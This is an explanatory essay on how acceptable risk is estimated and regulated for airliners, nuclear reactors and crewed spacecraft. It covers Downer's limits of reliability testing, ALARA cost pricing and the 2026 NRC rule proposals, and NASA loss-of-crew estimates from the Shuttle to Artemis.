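The first ground-proximity warning devices, from the 1970s, measured the height above the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. Later ones compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. The rate of fatal crashes in which pilots flew a controllable aircraft into the ground was 87 percent lower for third-generation jets than for second-generation ones. Airbus credits both these warnings and better navigation displays for the drop, but its figures can't show how much each contributed. Only one of Boeing's 31 accidents was of this kind, though a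 turboprop crash of the same kind killed 48 people in 2025.

**Collision warnings.** Since the end of 1993, US rules have required airliners with more than 30 seats to carry equipment that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. Boeing's figures for 2016–2025 include one fatal mid-air collision, the one at Washington. The equipment accounts for only part of the fall in collisions, because better radar and air traffic control also reduced them. It also adds a small risk of injury. In 2025, sudden manoeuvres in response to warnings seriously injured people on two flights.

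The flight controls on fourth-generation jets automatically stop pilots from, for example, raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. Airbus reports that fatal losses of control were 91 percent less frequent on these jets than on third-generation ones, and fatal runway excursions were 60 percent less frequent. Both figures compare averages since each generation entered service, so they include years when third-generation jets were flying but few fourth-generation ones existed.

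A crew can practise an engine failure in a simulator without risking an aircraft. Boeing's figures allow an indirect before-and-after comparison, with 42 fatal jet accidents on training, test, delivery and similar flights between 1959 and 2015 and none in the following ten years. Some of that improvement must come from safer testing and better aircraft. The figures also don't show how much simulator practice helps on passenger flights, which is the larger question.

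Crew resource management training teaches captains to ask for information and junior pilots to challenge mistakes. Airlines developed it after accidents in which someone in the cockpit noticed the problem but did not speak up forcefully enough. It became standard in the 1980s, when third-generation jets were also entering service, so a before-and-after comparison of accident rates would also include the effects of the new aircraft.

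In flight-data monitoring, airlines download recordings from ordinary flights and look for warning signs such as approaches that are too fast. This resembles learning from near misses, which the study by Madsen and colleagues linked to fewer accidents, but its separate effect on fatal accidents is uncertain. IATA's safety audits examine how airlines manage such programmes. Airlines on its audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. But well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit, so the audits' own effect is also uncertain.

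People have also become more likely to survive when an aircraft is destroyed. According to Boeing's totals, 51 percent of hull losses before 2016 involved deaths, compared with 30 percent in 2016–2025. In February 2025 a regional jet overturned on landing at Toronto, and all 80 people on board got out. Part of the drop may come from how hull losses are counted, since an old aircraft can be a hull loss after modest damage. But stronger seats, less flammable cabins and faster evacuations save lives without changing the probability of a system failure.

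### Downer's explanation

None of these causes explains how engineers could know, before a new airliner carried passengers, that its systems would fail so rarely. Downer argues that engineers cannot learn this from tests and calculations.

Reliability is the absence of failure, so anyone who predicts extreme reliability claims to have thought of nearly everything that could go wrong. Downer calls this difficulty a "march of nines" in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Going from 99.99 to 99.999 percent reliability means allowing for events that happen once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000. Each extra nine means accounting for rarer combinations of weather, wear and human action.

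A test helps only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and no procedure can establish that it does. To check that an engine survives a bird strike, engineers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Specialists still disagree about the species, number and speed of the birds. Calculations have the same weakness, because analysts must choose which dependencies between parts to include.

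The historians of engineering Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant reply that engineers need designs that work, not perfect knowledge, and that most technology does work. Downer accepts this for ordinary reliability. At one in a billion, however, small doubts matter. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that analysts have missed a flaw that would cause a catastrophe every 100,000 hours. That possibility alone contributes

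10^-3 × 10^-5 = 10^-8

per hour, ten times the target, however good the rest of the analysis is.

Downer's explanation for why airliners nonetheless do so well is that regulators and manufacturers rely mostly on experience with earlier aircraft. Three things make this possible:

- **Service experience.** Thousands of similar aircraft fly almost continuously, so rare faults appear and engineers can measure how often they occur.
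- **Design stability.** Manufacturers change a proven design only in small steps, so the record of old aircraft remains a guide to new ones.
- **Patient study of failures.** Investigators look for the exact cause of each accident or near miss, and manufacturers correct it. Downer borrows Constant's term "recursive practice" for this.

Studying failures and changing designs slowly depend on each other. The lessons of an accident are often very specific, such as how a certain joint corrodes in salty air, and a radical redesign would make them useless. A good record and a similar design are enough to predict a new aircraft's reliability, but improving it also requires studying failures. Manufacturers are this cautious partly because a reputation for crashes would ruin their sales. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before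 relying on them in airliners, although both promised to save weight and fuel.

The Boeing 737 fits this account well. Boeing has revised the same basic aircraft since the 1960s and reports 0.87 fatal hull losses per million departures for the first version, 0.27 for the second and 0.08 for the third. The later versions also flew when air travel was safer in general, so these rates do not isolate the effect of keeping the same basic design.

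The fourth version, the MAX, shows the weak point of relying on small changes to a familiar aircraft. MCAS was a small addition, and it contributed to two crashes. Downer notes that no rule can fully define a "light modification", so safety depends on the judgment of the people who decide what counts as one. In January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a door plug, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. Nobody died, but Downer thinks the mistake points to a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. He admits that one should hesitate to draw large conclusions from so few cases.

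Service records also cannot confirm that a particular failure condition on a particular aircraft meets the target. Showing with 95 percent confidence that one kind of failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours takes about 3 billion hours without that failure, and all the jets Boeing tracks have flown just under 2 billion since 1959. The records can support a claim about the average. If the roughly 10^-8 per hour from all system failures is spread over 100 conditions, each averages 10^-10.

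### Concorde as a test case

If airliners are safe because they resemble earlier airliners, one with a very different design should have been less safe. Concorde was such an airliner. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of other airliners. That speed required a different wing, which required unusual landing gear and a nose that tilted down so the pilots could see the runway. The speed also required heat-resistant alloys and a higher cruising altitude.

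Only 14 Concordes entered service, and by Downer's count they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, with one fatal accident. That is 20 fatal accidents per million flights, roughly 20 times the rate of other second-generation jets. The accident happened in July 2000, when an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of titanium on a Paris runway, setting off "a chain reaction of failures" (*When Systems Fracture*, Harvard Magazine) that killed 113 people. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety and should not have approved it.

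Concorde's record supports Downer's view, but one accident is too little evidence for such a firm conclusion. The 95 percent confidence interval for its fatal accident rate runs from about 0.5 to 110 per million flights. If Concorde had been as safe as other jets of its generation, which had about one fatal accident per million flights, the chance of at least one fatal accident in its 50,000 flights would have been about 5 percent. Its design standard allowed 10^-7 catastrophic system failures per hour. At that rate, if flights averaged four hours, the chance of at least one such failure would have been about 2 percent, though it is debatable whether an accident that began with runway debris counts as a system failure.

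The cause of the crash also complicates his account. French investigators found that Concorde's tyres had burst or deflated 57 times before the accident, and that debris had pierced a fuel tank in six of those cases, so the danger was evident even with a fleet of only 14. Operators and regulators had made some changes after earlier incidents, but not enough, and the crash was partly a failure to learn from those incidents.

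### Why reactors are harder to know

Downer thinks reactors are in Concorde's position. About 400 are operating, and together they run for some 3.5 million hours a year, while jets flew more than 20 times as many hours in 2025. Reactors also differ more from one another than jets do. Some use ordinary water for cooling, and others use heavy water or gas. Each type has several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks.

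The record of one plant is therefore a weak guide to another. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear specialists argued that the accidents had little bearing on reactors of other designs. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, another design's years without accidents are irrelevant too. Regulators then have to rely on tests and calculations, which he considers inadequate. He concludes that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown, and that reactors are probably less reliable than assessed. The observed core melt rate is consistent with this, since it is well above most recent calculations.

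Standardisation could answer part of the argument. France has 57 power reactors, and all but one belong to three standard series, so a fault at one plant is a useful warning for many others. In late 2021 the French operator found cracks in safety pipes at the Civaux plant, then inspected and repaired similar reactors. But a shared design can also mean a shared fault, and the repairs took many reactors out of service at once. Standardisation does not solve the shortage of experience either. Even if all 57 reactors were identical, they would have to run for more than 500 years without a core melt to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 10^-4 per reactor-year.

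Operators can make up for some of this by sharing what they learn from lesser events. Pump failures, valve failures and unplanned shutdowns provide far more data than meltdowns, and a stuck valve at one plant can lead to better training at every plant. Downer grants that the nuclear industry learns useful general lessons this way, such as not putting all the backup generators where one flood could reach them. But he doubts that it can learn enough about rare combinations of faults, which may never appear in the records of ordinary failures.

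Safety margins are a better reply. An aircraft has to be light and must keep flying after a failure, whereas a reactor can sit behind a metre of concrete and stay shut down while operators deal with a fault. Reactor designers can therefore add strength and time instead of relying on a precise probability, and a containment building can protect the public even when the core melts, as it did at Three Mile Island. But a margin works only against dangers of roughly the size designers expected, and the Fukushima tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's defences allowed for.

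Downer therefore makes a stronger case against treating a calculated 10^-7 as a fact than against the safety of reactors in general. His recommendations mostly follow from the uncertainty in such calculations. He says regulators should study what a severe accident would do as well as how likely it is, prepare for large radioactive releases, and reconsider putting several reactors on one site.

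## How cost, regulators and politics move the accepted level

Nuclear regulators can require more safety than a limit or goal specifies. How much more they require depends largely on how much money they think the extra safety is worth and on how strongly the government wants reactors built.

### A price for radiation exposure

Reactors expose workers and neighbours to a little radiation even in normal operation. American rules limit the yearly dose to 5 rem for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. Below those limits, the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") rule requires plants to make "every reasonable effort" to reduce doses further, taking account of technology, cost and the public interest in nuclear energy.

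ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. If so, every reduction in dose lowers the risk, and somebody has to decide when to stop. The NRC decides by putting a price on each person-rem, a unit of collective dose. One person-rem can be 1 rem to one person or a thousandth of a rem to each of 1,000 people.

The commissioners set the first price, $1,000, in 1975, when deciding how far plants should clean up their routine releases. Published estimates ranged from $10 to $980. The commissioners admitted there was no consensus and called their figure interim, but the rule on radioactive waste systems still contains it, according to the NRC.

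Later prices came from a calculation. NRC staff multiplied the value of a statistical life, which is what people would together pay to prevent one expected death, by the harm expected from each person-rem:

1995: $3 million × 7.3 × 10^-4 ≈ $2,000

2022: $9 million × 5.8 × 10^-4 ≈ $5,200

The 1995 risk figure included non-fatal cancers and hereditary effects, while the 2022 figure covers only cancer deaths.

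Most of the rise since 1975 is inflation. The 2022 price is in 2014 dollars. In those dollars, the original $1,000 would be about $4,400, and the $2,000 set in 1995 would be about $3,100. The comparison is imperfect because from 1985 to 1995 the $1,000 also covered property damage outside the plant, which the NRC now counts separately.

The price assigned to each person-rem avoided can determine whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose extra shielding costs $150,000 and spares workers 50 person-rem. The benefit is $50,000 at $1,000 per person-rem and $100,000 at $2,000, so the shielding costs more than it is worth at either price. At $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit is $260,000, which exceeds the cost.

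### Britain's heavier thumb on the scale

The British duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) covers accidents as well as routine radiation doses. It matters most for risks between two bounds set by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). For the public, the bounds are yearly risks of death of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. For workers, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. Between the bounds, operators must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner's death.

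The word "grossly" means that a precaution can be required even when its cost exceeds its benefit. Suppose a precaution costs £6 million and is expected to prevent one death, which the government values at £2 million. It would fail a plain comparison of cost and benefit. But British nuclear inspectors have multiplied the benefit by about 2 for low risks to the public and by up to 10 for high ones. If the risk were low, the operator would have to spend only up to £4 million and could refuse the precaution. If the risk were high, the limit could rise to £20 million and the operator would have to pay.

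### When an existing plant must change

American regulators face a stricter test when they want to change a plant they have already approved. In 1985 the NRC began to require that the benefits of such a change, called a backfit, justify its costs. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the agency may not consider cost when deciding what counts as "adequate protection" of the public, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The NRC revised its backfit rule the next year.

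The current rule, eCFR's *Backfitting*, exempts the NRC from the cost test when it ensures adequate protection, enforces an existing rule or redefines adequate protection. The commissioners can therefore avoid the test by deciding that the old level of protection was too low. In 2012, after Fukushima, they relied on adequate protection to order portable pumps and generators.

The vent filters that NRC staff recommended after Fukushima had to pass the cost test. Opening a vent relieves pressure that could burst the containment, but without a filter it can also release radioactive material. Staff put the cost at about $15 million for each of 31 reactors, which had 25 years left on their licences on average, according to the NRC's *Evaluation of Options*. Suppose each reactor had a core damage frequency of 2 × 10^-5 per year. The chance of an accident in 25 years would be about 1 in 2,000, and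 to pay for itself the filter would have to prevent harm worth

$15 million ÷ (25 × 2 × 10^-5) = $30 billion

in that one accident. Discounting future benefits at 7 percent a year, a rate the NRC commonly uses, would raise the figure to about $64 billion. A stronger vent without a filter cost about $2 million, so it would have to prevent only $4 billion of harm before discounting.

The result depends heavily on the assumed accident frequency. At 10^-4 per year, which is closer to the world's accident record, a filter would break even if it prevented $6 billion of harm per accident. At 10^-5, it would need to prevent $60 billion. Two commissioners who agreed about the value of a life could therefore vote differently if only one trusted the calculated frequencies.

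In the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements for Containment*, staff acknowledged that their numbers were very sensitive to such assumptions. They also weighed factors they could not put a dollar value on, including defence in depth, and concluded that filters were justified. According to *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, an account by Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, voted to order filters in 2013. Three commissioners preferred to pursue filtering through a slower rulemaking, and one voted against the order. The NRC ordered stronger vents without filters and abandoned the filtering rule in 2015.

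### Separating regulators from promoters

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated reactors, and its attempt to keep its emergency cooling tests quiet showed how the two roles could conflict. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

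Other governments and industries made similar changes, usually after a disaster. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mandate in 1996, a few months after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with one outside that ministry.

It is hard to tell how much separating regulation from promotion improved safety. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years after the United States split up the AEC, and the Kemeny inquiry found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived at the NRC. A new agency inherits staff and habits from the old one. The Japanese case is better evidence that combining the two jobs is dangerous, since officials there had been slow to press the Fukushima plant's owner about tsunamis.

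A separate regulator can also relax its demands to limit an owner's costs. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year and check for cracks on top of the reactor vessel. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its planned spring refuelling shutdown, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit FirstEnergy's losses.

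### Owners, insurers and the operators' institute

Three Mile Island supports Chauncey Starr's argument that owners have their own reasons to prevent a meltdown. The accident damaged a reactor that had been in commercial operation for only three months. It caused no immediate deaths, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion, of which insurance covered only about $300 million, and the owner nearly went bankrupt.

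The argument is weaker for harm outside the plant. American law caps the industry's liability for an accident, so an owner does not bear the full cost of a very large release. A vent filter also does not save the reactor, which is already ruined by the time the filter is needed.

An accident at one owner's plant can also hurt the other owners. After Three Mile Island, utilities expected that another meltdown anywhere might close all their plants, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other plants to watch how a plant runs. It then grades the plant, and the chief executives learn one another's grades, so a poor one is embarrassing. The utilities' joint insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade also costs the utility money.

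INPO's best-known intervention was at Peach Bottom. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. Early in 1988 INPO's president told the board of the plant's owner that the company's management was to blame, and the company's chief executive soon left. INPO could force a change, but it took years and a government shutdown to do so.

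INPO keeps its grades confidential. Managers may speak more frankly as a result, but outsiders cannot check whether the grades predict accidents. INPO deserves some of the credit for the fall in unplanned shutdowns after Three Mile Island, though the NRC introduced new training and equipment rules at the same time.

### Competition and profit

In both industries, economists have tested whether cost pressure makes owners careless about safety. Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones later had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller airlines in the group. Yet the fatal accident rate kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Both can be true because the FAA continued to regulate safety and technology was improving for all airlines.

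Price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to competitive power companies, mostly around 2000. Catherine Hausman compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales, and found that safety did not get worse and improved on some measures. A likely reason is that a competitive owner earns nothing while its reactor is shut, so the repairs and training that keep it running pay for themselves.

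No American reactor melted down in the period, so Hausman had to measure safety by fairly common events, such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. A company could do well on these measures while neglecting a rare danger such as a flood. The two studies suggest that financial distress is more worrying than competition itself.

### The American order of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, noted that the United States had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. It blamed the NRC for guarding against "the most remote risks" without regard to the cost.

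Between 2012 and 2018 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed 14 large reactors, and their owners finished two. The other 12 projects failed after licensing, mostly because of construction costs and cheap natural gas. Regulation can add to construction costs, so the NRC may have contributed to these failures, but refusals to license were not the main obstacle.

The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and directed it to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. It also required the NRC's mission to include facilitating nuclear power, which partly restored the arrangement Congress ended in 1974. The order called for staff cuts, though not necessarily in licensing. It reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had proposed the first trial safety goals, to the minimum the law requires.

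### What the NRC proposed in July 2026

The NRC has proposed deleting the term ALARA from its regulations while keeping the yearly dose limits of 5 rem for workers and 100 millirem for the public. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with more precautions as doses approach a limit. As now, workers who might receive 100 millirem a year would need training, and those who might receive 500 would need individual monitoring. For the public, a plant could ignore projected doses below 25 millirem a year. Above that, it could compare the cost of a precaution with a benefit of $5,200 per person-rem avoided (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*).

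Some limits would loosen. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year, provided the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. Plants could apply for higher public limits case by case. The constraint on radioactive emissions would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year.

The NRC departed from the order's position on the science by keeping the linear model as the best available. It considered a fixed threshold below which radiation would count as harmless, but found too little evidence for one. It did argue that ALARA had turned into an expectation of endless reductions. As recently as 2021, the agency had rejected petitions to drop ALARA on the ground that the duty required only reasonable measures.

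The companion proposal covers licensing, from the first design approvals to plant closure. It would focus construction oversight on the systems most important to safety, allow some early site work under a more general licence, and change emergency planning and quality assurance. Licence renewals could last 40 years instead of 20, which could eventually allow a reactor to run for 100 years, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

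The order's deadline passed on 23 November 2026, and neither rule was final by early December. The NRC planned to publish the radiation rule on 17 February 2027 and the licensing rule on 26 February, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

### The case for less caution

Supporters of the change argue that the last reductions in dose prevent very little harm. Under the linear model, 25 millirem adds about a 1 in 70,000 chance of dying from cancer. The true figure could be lower, or even zero. No study can settle the question, because about a fifth of Americans die of cancer anyway, and so small an increase can't be detected among those deaths.

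Precautions can also do harm. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing in slightly contaminated air. The gear slows the worker down and can cause heat stress that is more dangerous than the radiation (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

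A company designing a new reactor cannot easily tell from the word "reasonable" how thick to make the concrete. NRC chairman Ho Nieh calls the standard a moving target. The NRC says that plants vary widely in what they spend to avoid a person-rem, and that they generally spend far more than the price the agency itself puts on avoiding one. This may be a sign of excessive caution, but the agency's 2022 review of the price gave another reason. Plants save on labour when each worker can stay longer in a radioactive area.

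A government that refuses a small nuclear risk can end up accepting a larger one, without choosing to, from the fuels that replace nuclear power. Germany decided after Fukushima to close all its reactors, and coal and gas replaced much of their output. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

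### The case for keeping the duty

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, argues that the NRC's position is inconsistent. He says that if no dose is known to be safe, dropping the duty to reduce doses below the limits lets people receive more cancer-causing radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money" (Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026)). He would improve ALARA instead, noting that it already allows trade-offs with cost.

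The worker limit is the weakest part of the proposal. International advisers recommend an average of 2 rem a year, but the United States kept its limit at 5. One reason NRC staff gave for not lowering it was that ALARA programmes already kept doses below the limit (NRC, 2012). Without ALARA, that reason is much weaker. By the NRC's risk figure, a worker who received the full 5 rem would have about a 1 in 340 chance of dying from that year's exposure, roughly three times the highest yearly risk that Britain tolerates for workers. Higley thinks the United States may need to adopt the international limit if ALARA is dropped.

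The industry replies that doses will stay far below the limits, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. This is Starr's argument again. It is persuasive about workers' doses, because the owner pays for their time, but less so about the doses of people living nearby.

The NRC expects the rule to save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, an extra 2,000 person-rem a year, or roughly one additional cancer death, would cancel the savings. If doses barely change, as the agency expects, the rule is worth having. But the savings are tiny beside the more than $30 billion that the two newest American reactors cost, so ALARA can hardly have kept nuclear power out of the market. Supporters of the rule can answer that the main savings would come from reactors nobody has designed yet, and the NRC did not quantify every benefit.

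Weaker oversight may matter more than the wording on doses. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, and in March 2026 the NRC approved a leaner inspection programme. E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) reports Nieh as saying that the White House was not pressing the agency on ALARA. Even so, commissioners who can lose their jobs will find it harder to refuse a president who wants reactors quickly. Any effect on accidents could take decades to show.

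### Britain's taskforce

A British review reached a similar diagnosis in 2025. That year the government appointed a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of the competition regulator. Its final report in November described Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power and blamed overlapping regulators and a culture that rewarded caution. Its examples included spending unrelated to radiation, such as about £700 million on measures to protect fish at the Hinkley Point C plant.

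The British taskforce made 47 recommendations, including creating a single commission to lead nuclear regulation. It wanted clearer guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means and when a risk is already low enough, so that operators would not spend heavily on tiny reductions in risk to satisfy ALARP. The government accepted the recommendations in principle, but wildlife groups objected to the proposed changes to environmental rules. The NRC had considered clarifying its own term, "reasonably achievable", but decided that the clarification would not last.

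## Why accepted risk in human spaceflight remains high

Astronauts accept far more risk than airline passengers or people who live near nuclear reactors. NASA's limit for the first two Artemis Moon landings allows a 1-in-30 chance that the crew will die on the mission, while an airline passenger's risk of death in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 13.7 million per boarding. Spacecraft fly rarely and their designs change greatly between programmes, so the risk is hard to estimate and to reduce. Their crews are also volunteers who know the vehicle well.

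### What NASA believed about the Space Shuttle

NASA tried to calculate the risk early in the Apollo programme. One estimate gave less than a 5 percent chance of landing people on the Moon and returning them safely. Another predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three came back. According to a NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the agency then stopped such analyses to avoid alarming the public and did not use them when it designed the Shuttle. The early estimates look far too pessimistic, since Apollo crews landed six times and nobody died in flight, though a fire on the ground killed three astronauts in 1967. But without the calculations, nobody had to reconcile the very different beliefs about risk inside the agency.

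Those beliefs came to light after 28 January 1986, when the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman described estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew that ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

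The record of past rockets did not support the managers' figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the record came from uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. They may have confused a target with an estimate of the risk.

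The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman used the test record to make a rough estimate of engine risk. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems engineers already knew about.

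Feynman also found that NASA had loosened its own criteria to keep to its launch schedule. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the depth that would cause failure. Officials called this a safety factor of three, although the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. A seal of the same type failed on Challenger. NASA at first let engine turbine blades run for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. It eventually let them run for up to the shortest time after which inspectors had found cracks.

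The software was an exception. A separate group tested it as a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious. This shows NASA could keep to strict standards, at least where it had people whose job was to look for faults.

### Reconstructing the risk

NASA later used PRA to estimate the risk of past Shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) combined the final risk model with what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights. It found that the first flight, in 1981, had about a 1-in-12 chance of killing its crew. Engineers at the time had calculated between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA review clears SpaceX crew capsule for first astronaut mission* (2020). By the end of the programme, the risk was about 1 in 90.

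Most of the improvement came in steps after accidents. Hamlin found little progress in the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. The risk later rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, and more foam struck the Shuttle. In 2003 foam punctured Columbia's wing, and the vehicle broke up on its return, killing seven more astronauts. The changes that followed cut the risk by about 35 percent.

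NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, an observed rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' figure and 39 percent at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The 95 percent confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, which excludes the managers' figure but is too wide to distinguish between closer estimates. A study just after Challenger put the risk at 1 in 78, as the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reported, and a more limited assessment in 1998 put it at 1 in 234. Both estimates are consistent with two losses in 135 missions.

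The reconstruction is hard to check. A collectSPACE account of a NASA safety study gives risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Those rates imply 2.6 expected losses over the 25 missions up to and including Challenger's last flight, but there was only one. The chance of one loss or none at those rates was about one in four, so the figures are plausible. But the analysts knew which parts had failed, which may have led them to overestimate those risks.

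A detailed PRA before the Challenger flight would have underestimated the risk, but it would have been much closer than 1 in 100,000. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents and found that the actual risk before the flight was about five times what such an assessment would have shown. The actual risk was 1 in 10, and the assessment would have given about 1 in 50. The researchers suggest leaving a margin for unrecognised dangers. If a new vehicle's true risk is likely to be five times the calculated one, a designer who has to meet a limit of 1 in 270 should aim for a calculated risk of 1 in 1,350.

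### Limits for today's crews

After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA paid SpaceX and Boeing to develop capsules that would take astronauts to the International Space Station. Their contracts required a loss-of-crew probability of no more than 1 in 270 for a whole 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* defines loss of crew as the death or permanent disability of one or more people on board. NASA also set a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the launch alone, which left nearly three-quarters of the permitted risk for the months in orbit and the return.

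Both companies found the requirement difficult. In 2017 a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called it the programme's "number one safety-related concern". SpaceX met it partly by changing the spacecraft and partly through what SpaceNews calls "operational mitigations", such as inspecting the docked capsule for damage from tiny meteoroids and debris. Before SpaceX's first crewed flight, in May 2020, NASA calculated the risk at 1 in 276, and the chance that the mission would fail but the crew would return safely at 1 in 60.

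The difference between 1 in 276 and 1 in 270 is only about 2 percent, and the choice of method could easily change the result by more than that. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) that results could vary depending on who inside NASA did the analysis. *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays* explains that NASA's offices differed on how they set the requirement, which model of orbital debris they used and whether they counted mitigations. NASA's inspector general now lists the threshold for the same 210-day mission as 1 in 200.

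Flight experience cannot soon show whether the risk is as low as 1 in 270 per flight. SpaceX's capsule has carried crews about 20 times without a death, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 1 in 7. Confirming 1 in 270 with the same confidence would take about 800 flights without a death.

Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, has much looser limits. For the first two landings, the threshold is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission from launch to splashdown, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). That leaves about 1 in 120 for launch, the trip to the Moon and the return to Earth.

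| Programme | Chance of losing the crew | Kind of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1 in 10 | Inspector general's estimate | A lunar mission |
| Shuttle at retirement | About 1 in 90 | Calculated risk | One Shuttle mission |
| Commercial crew | 1 in 270 | Contract requirement | 210 days at the space station, with launch and return |
| Artemis | 1 in 30 | NASA threshold | Each of the first two landing missions, launch to splashdown |

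Accepted risk fell about threefold both from the Shuttle to the commercial capsules and from Apollo to Artemis, but it rose ninefold from the commercial capsules to Artemis. NASA accepted the increase because landing on the Moon is harder than reaching the space station. SpaceX's lander needs an estimated 10 to 20 tanker flights to refuel in Earth orbit, and nobody has transferred fuel in space on that scale. A limit of 1 in 270 would probably have ruled out a landing this decade.

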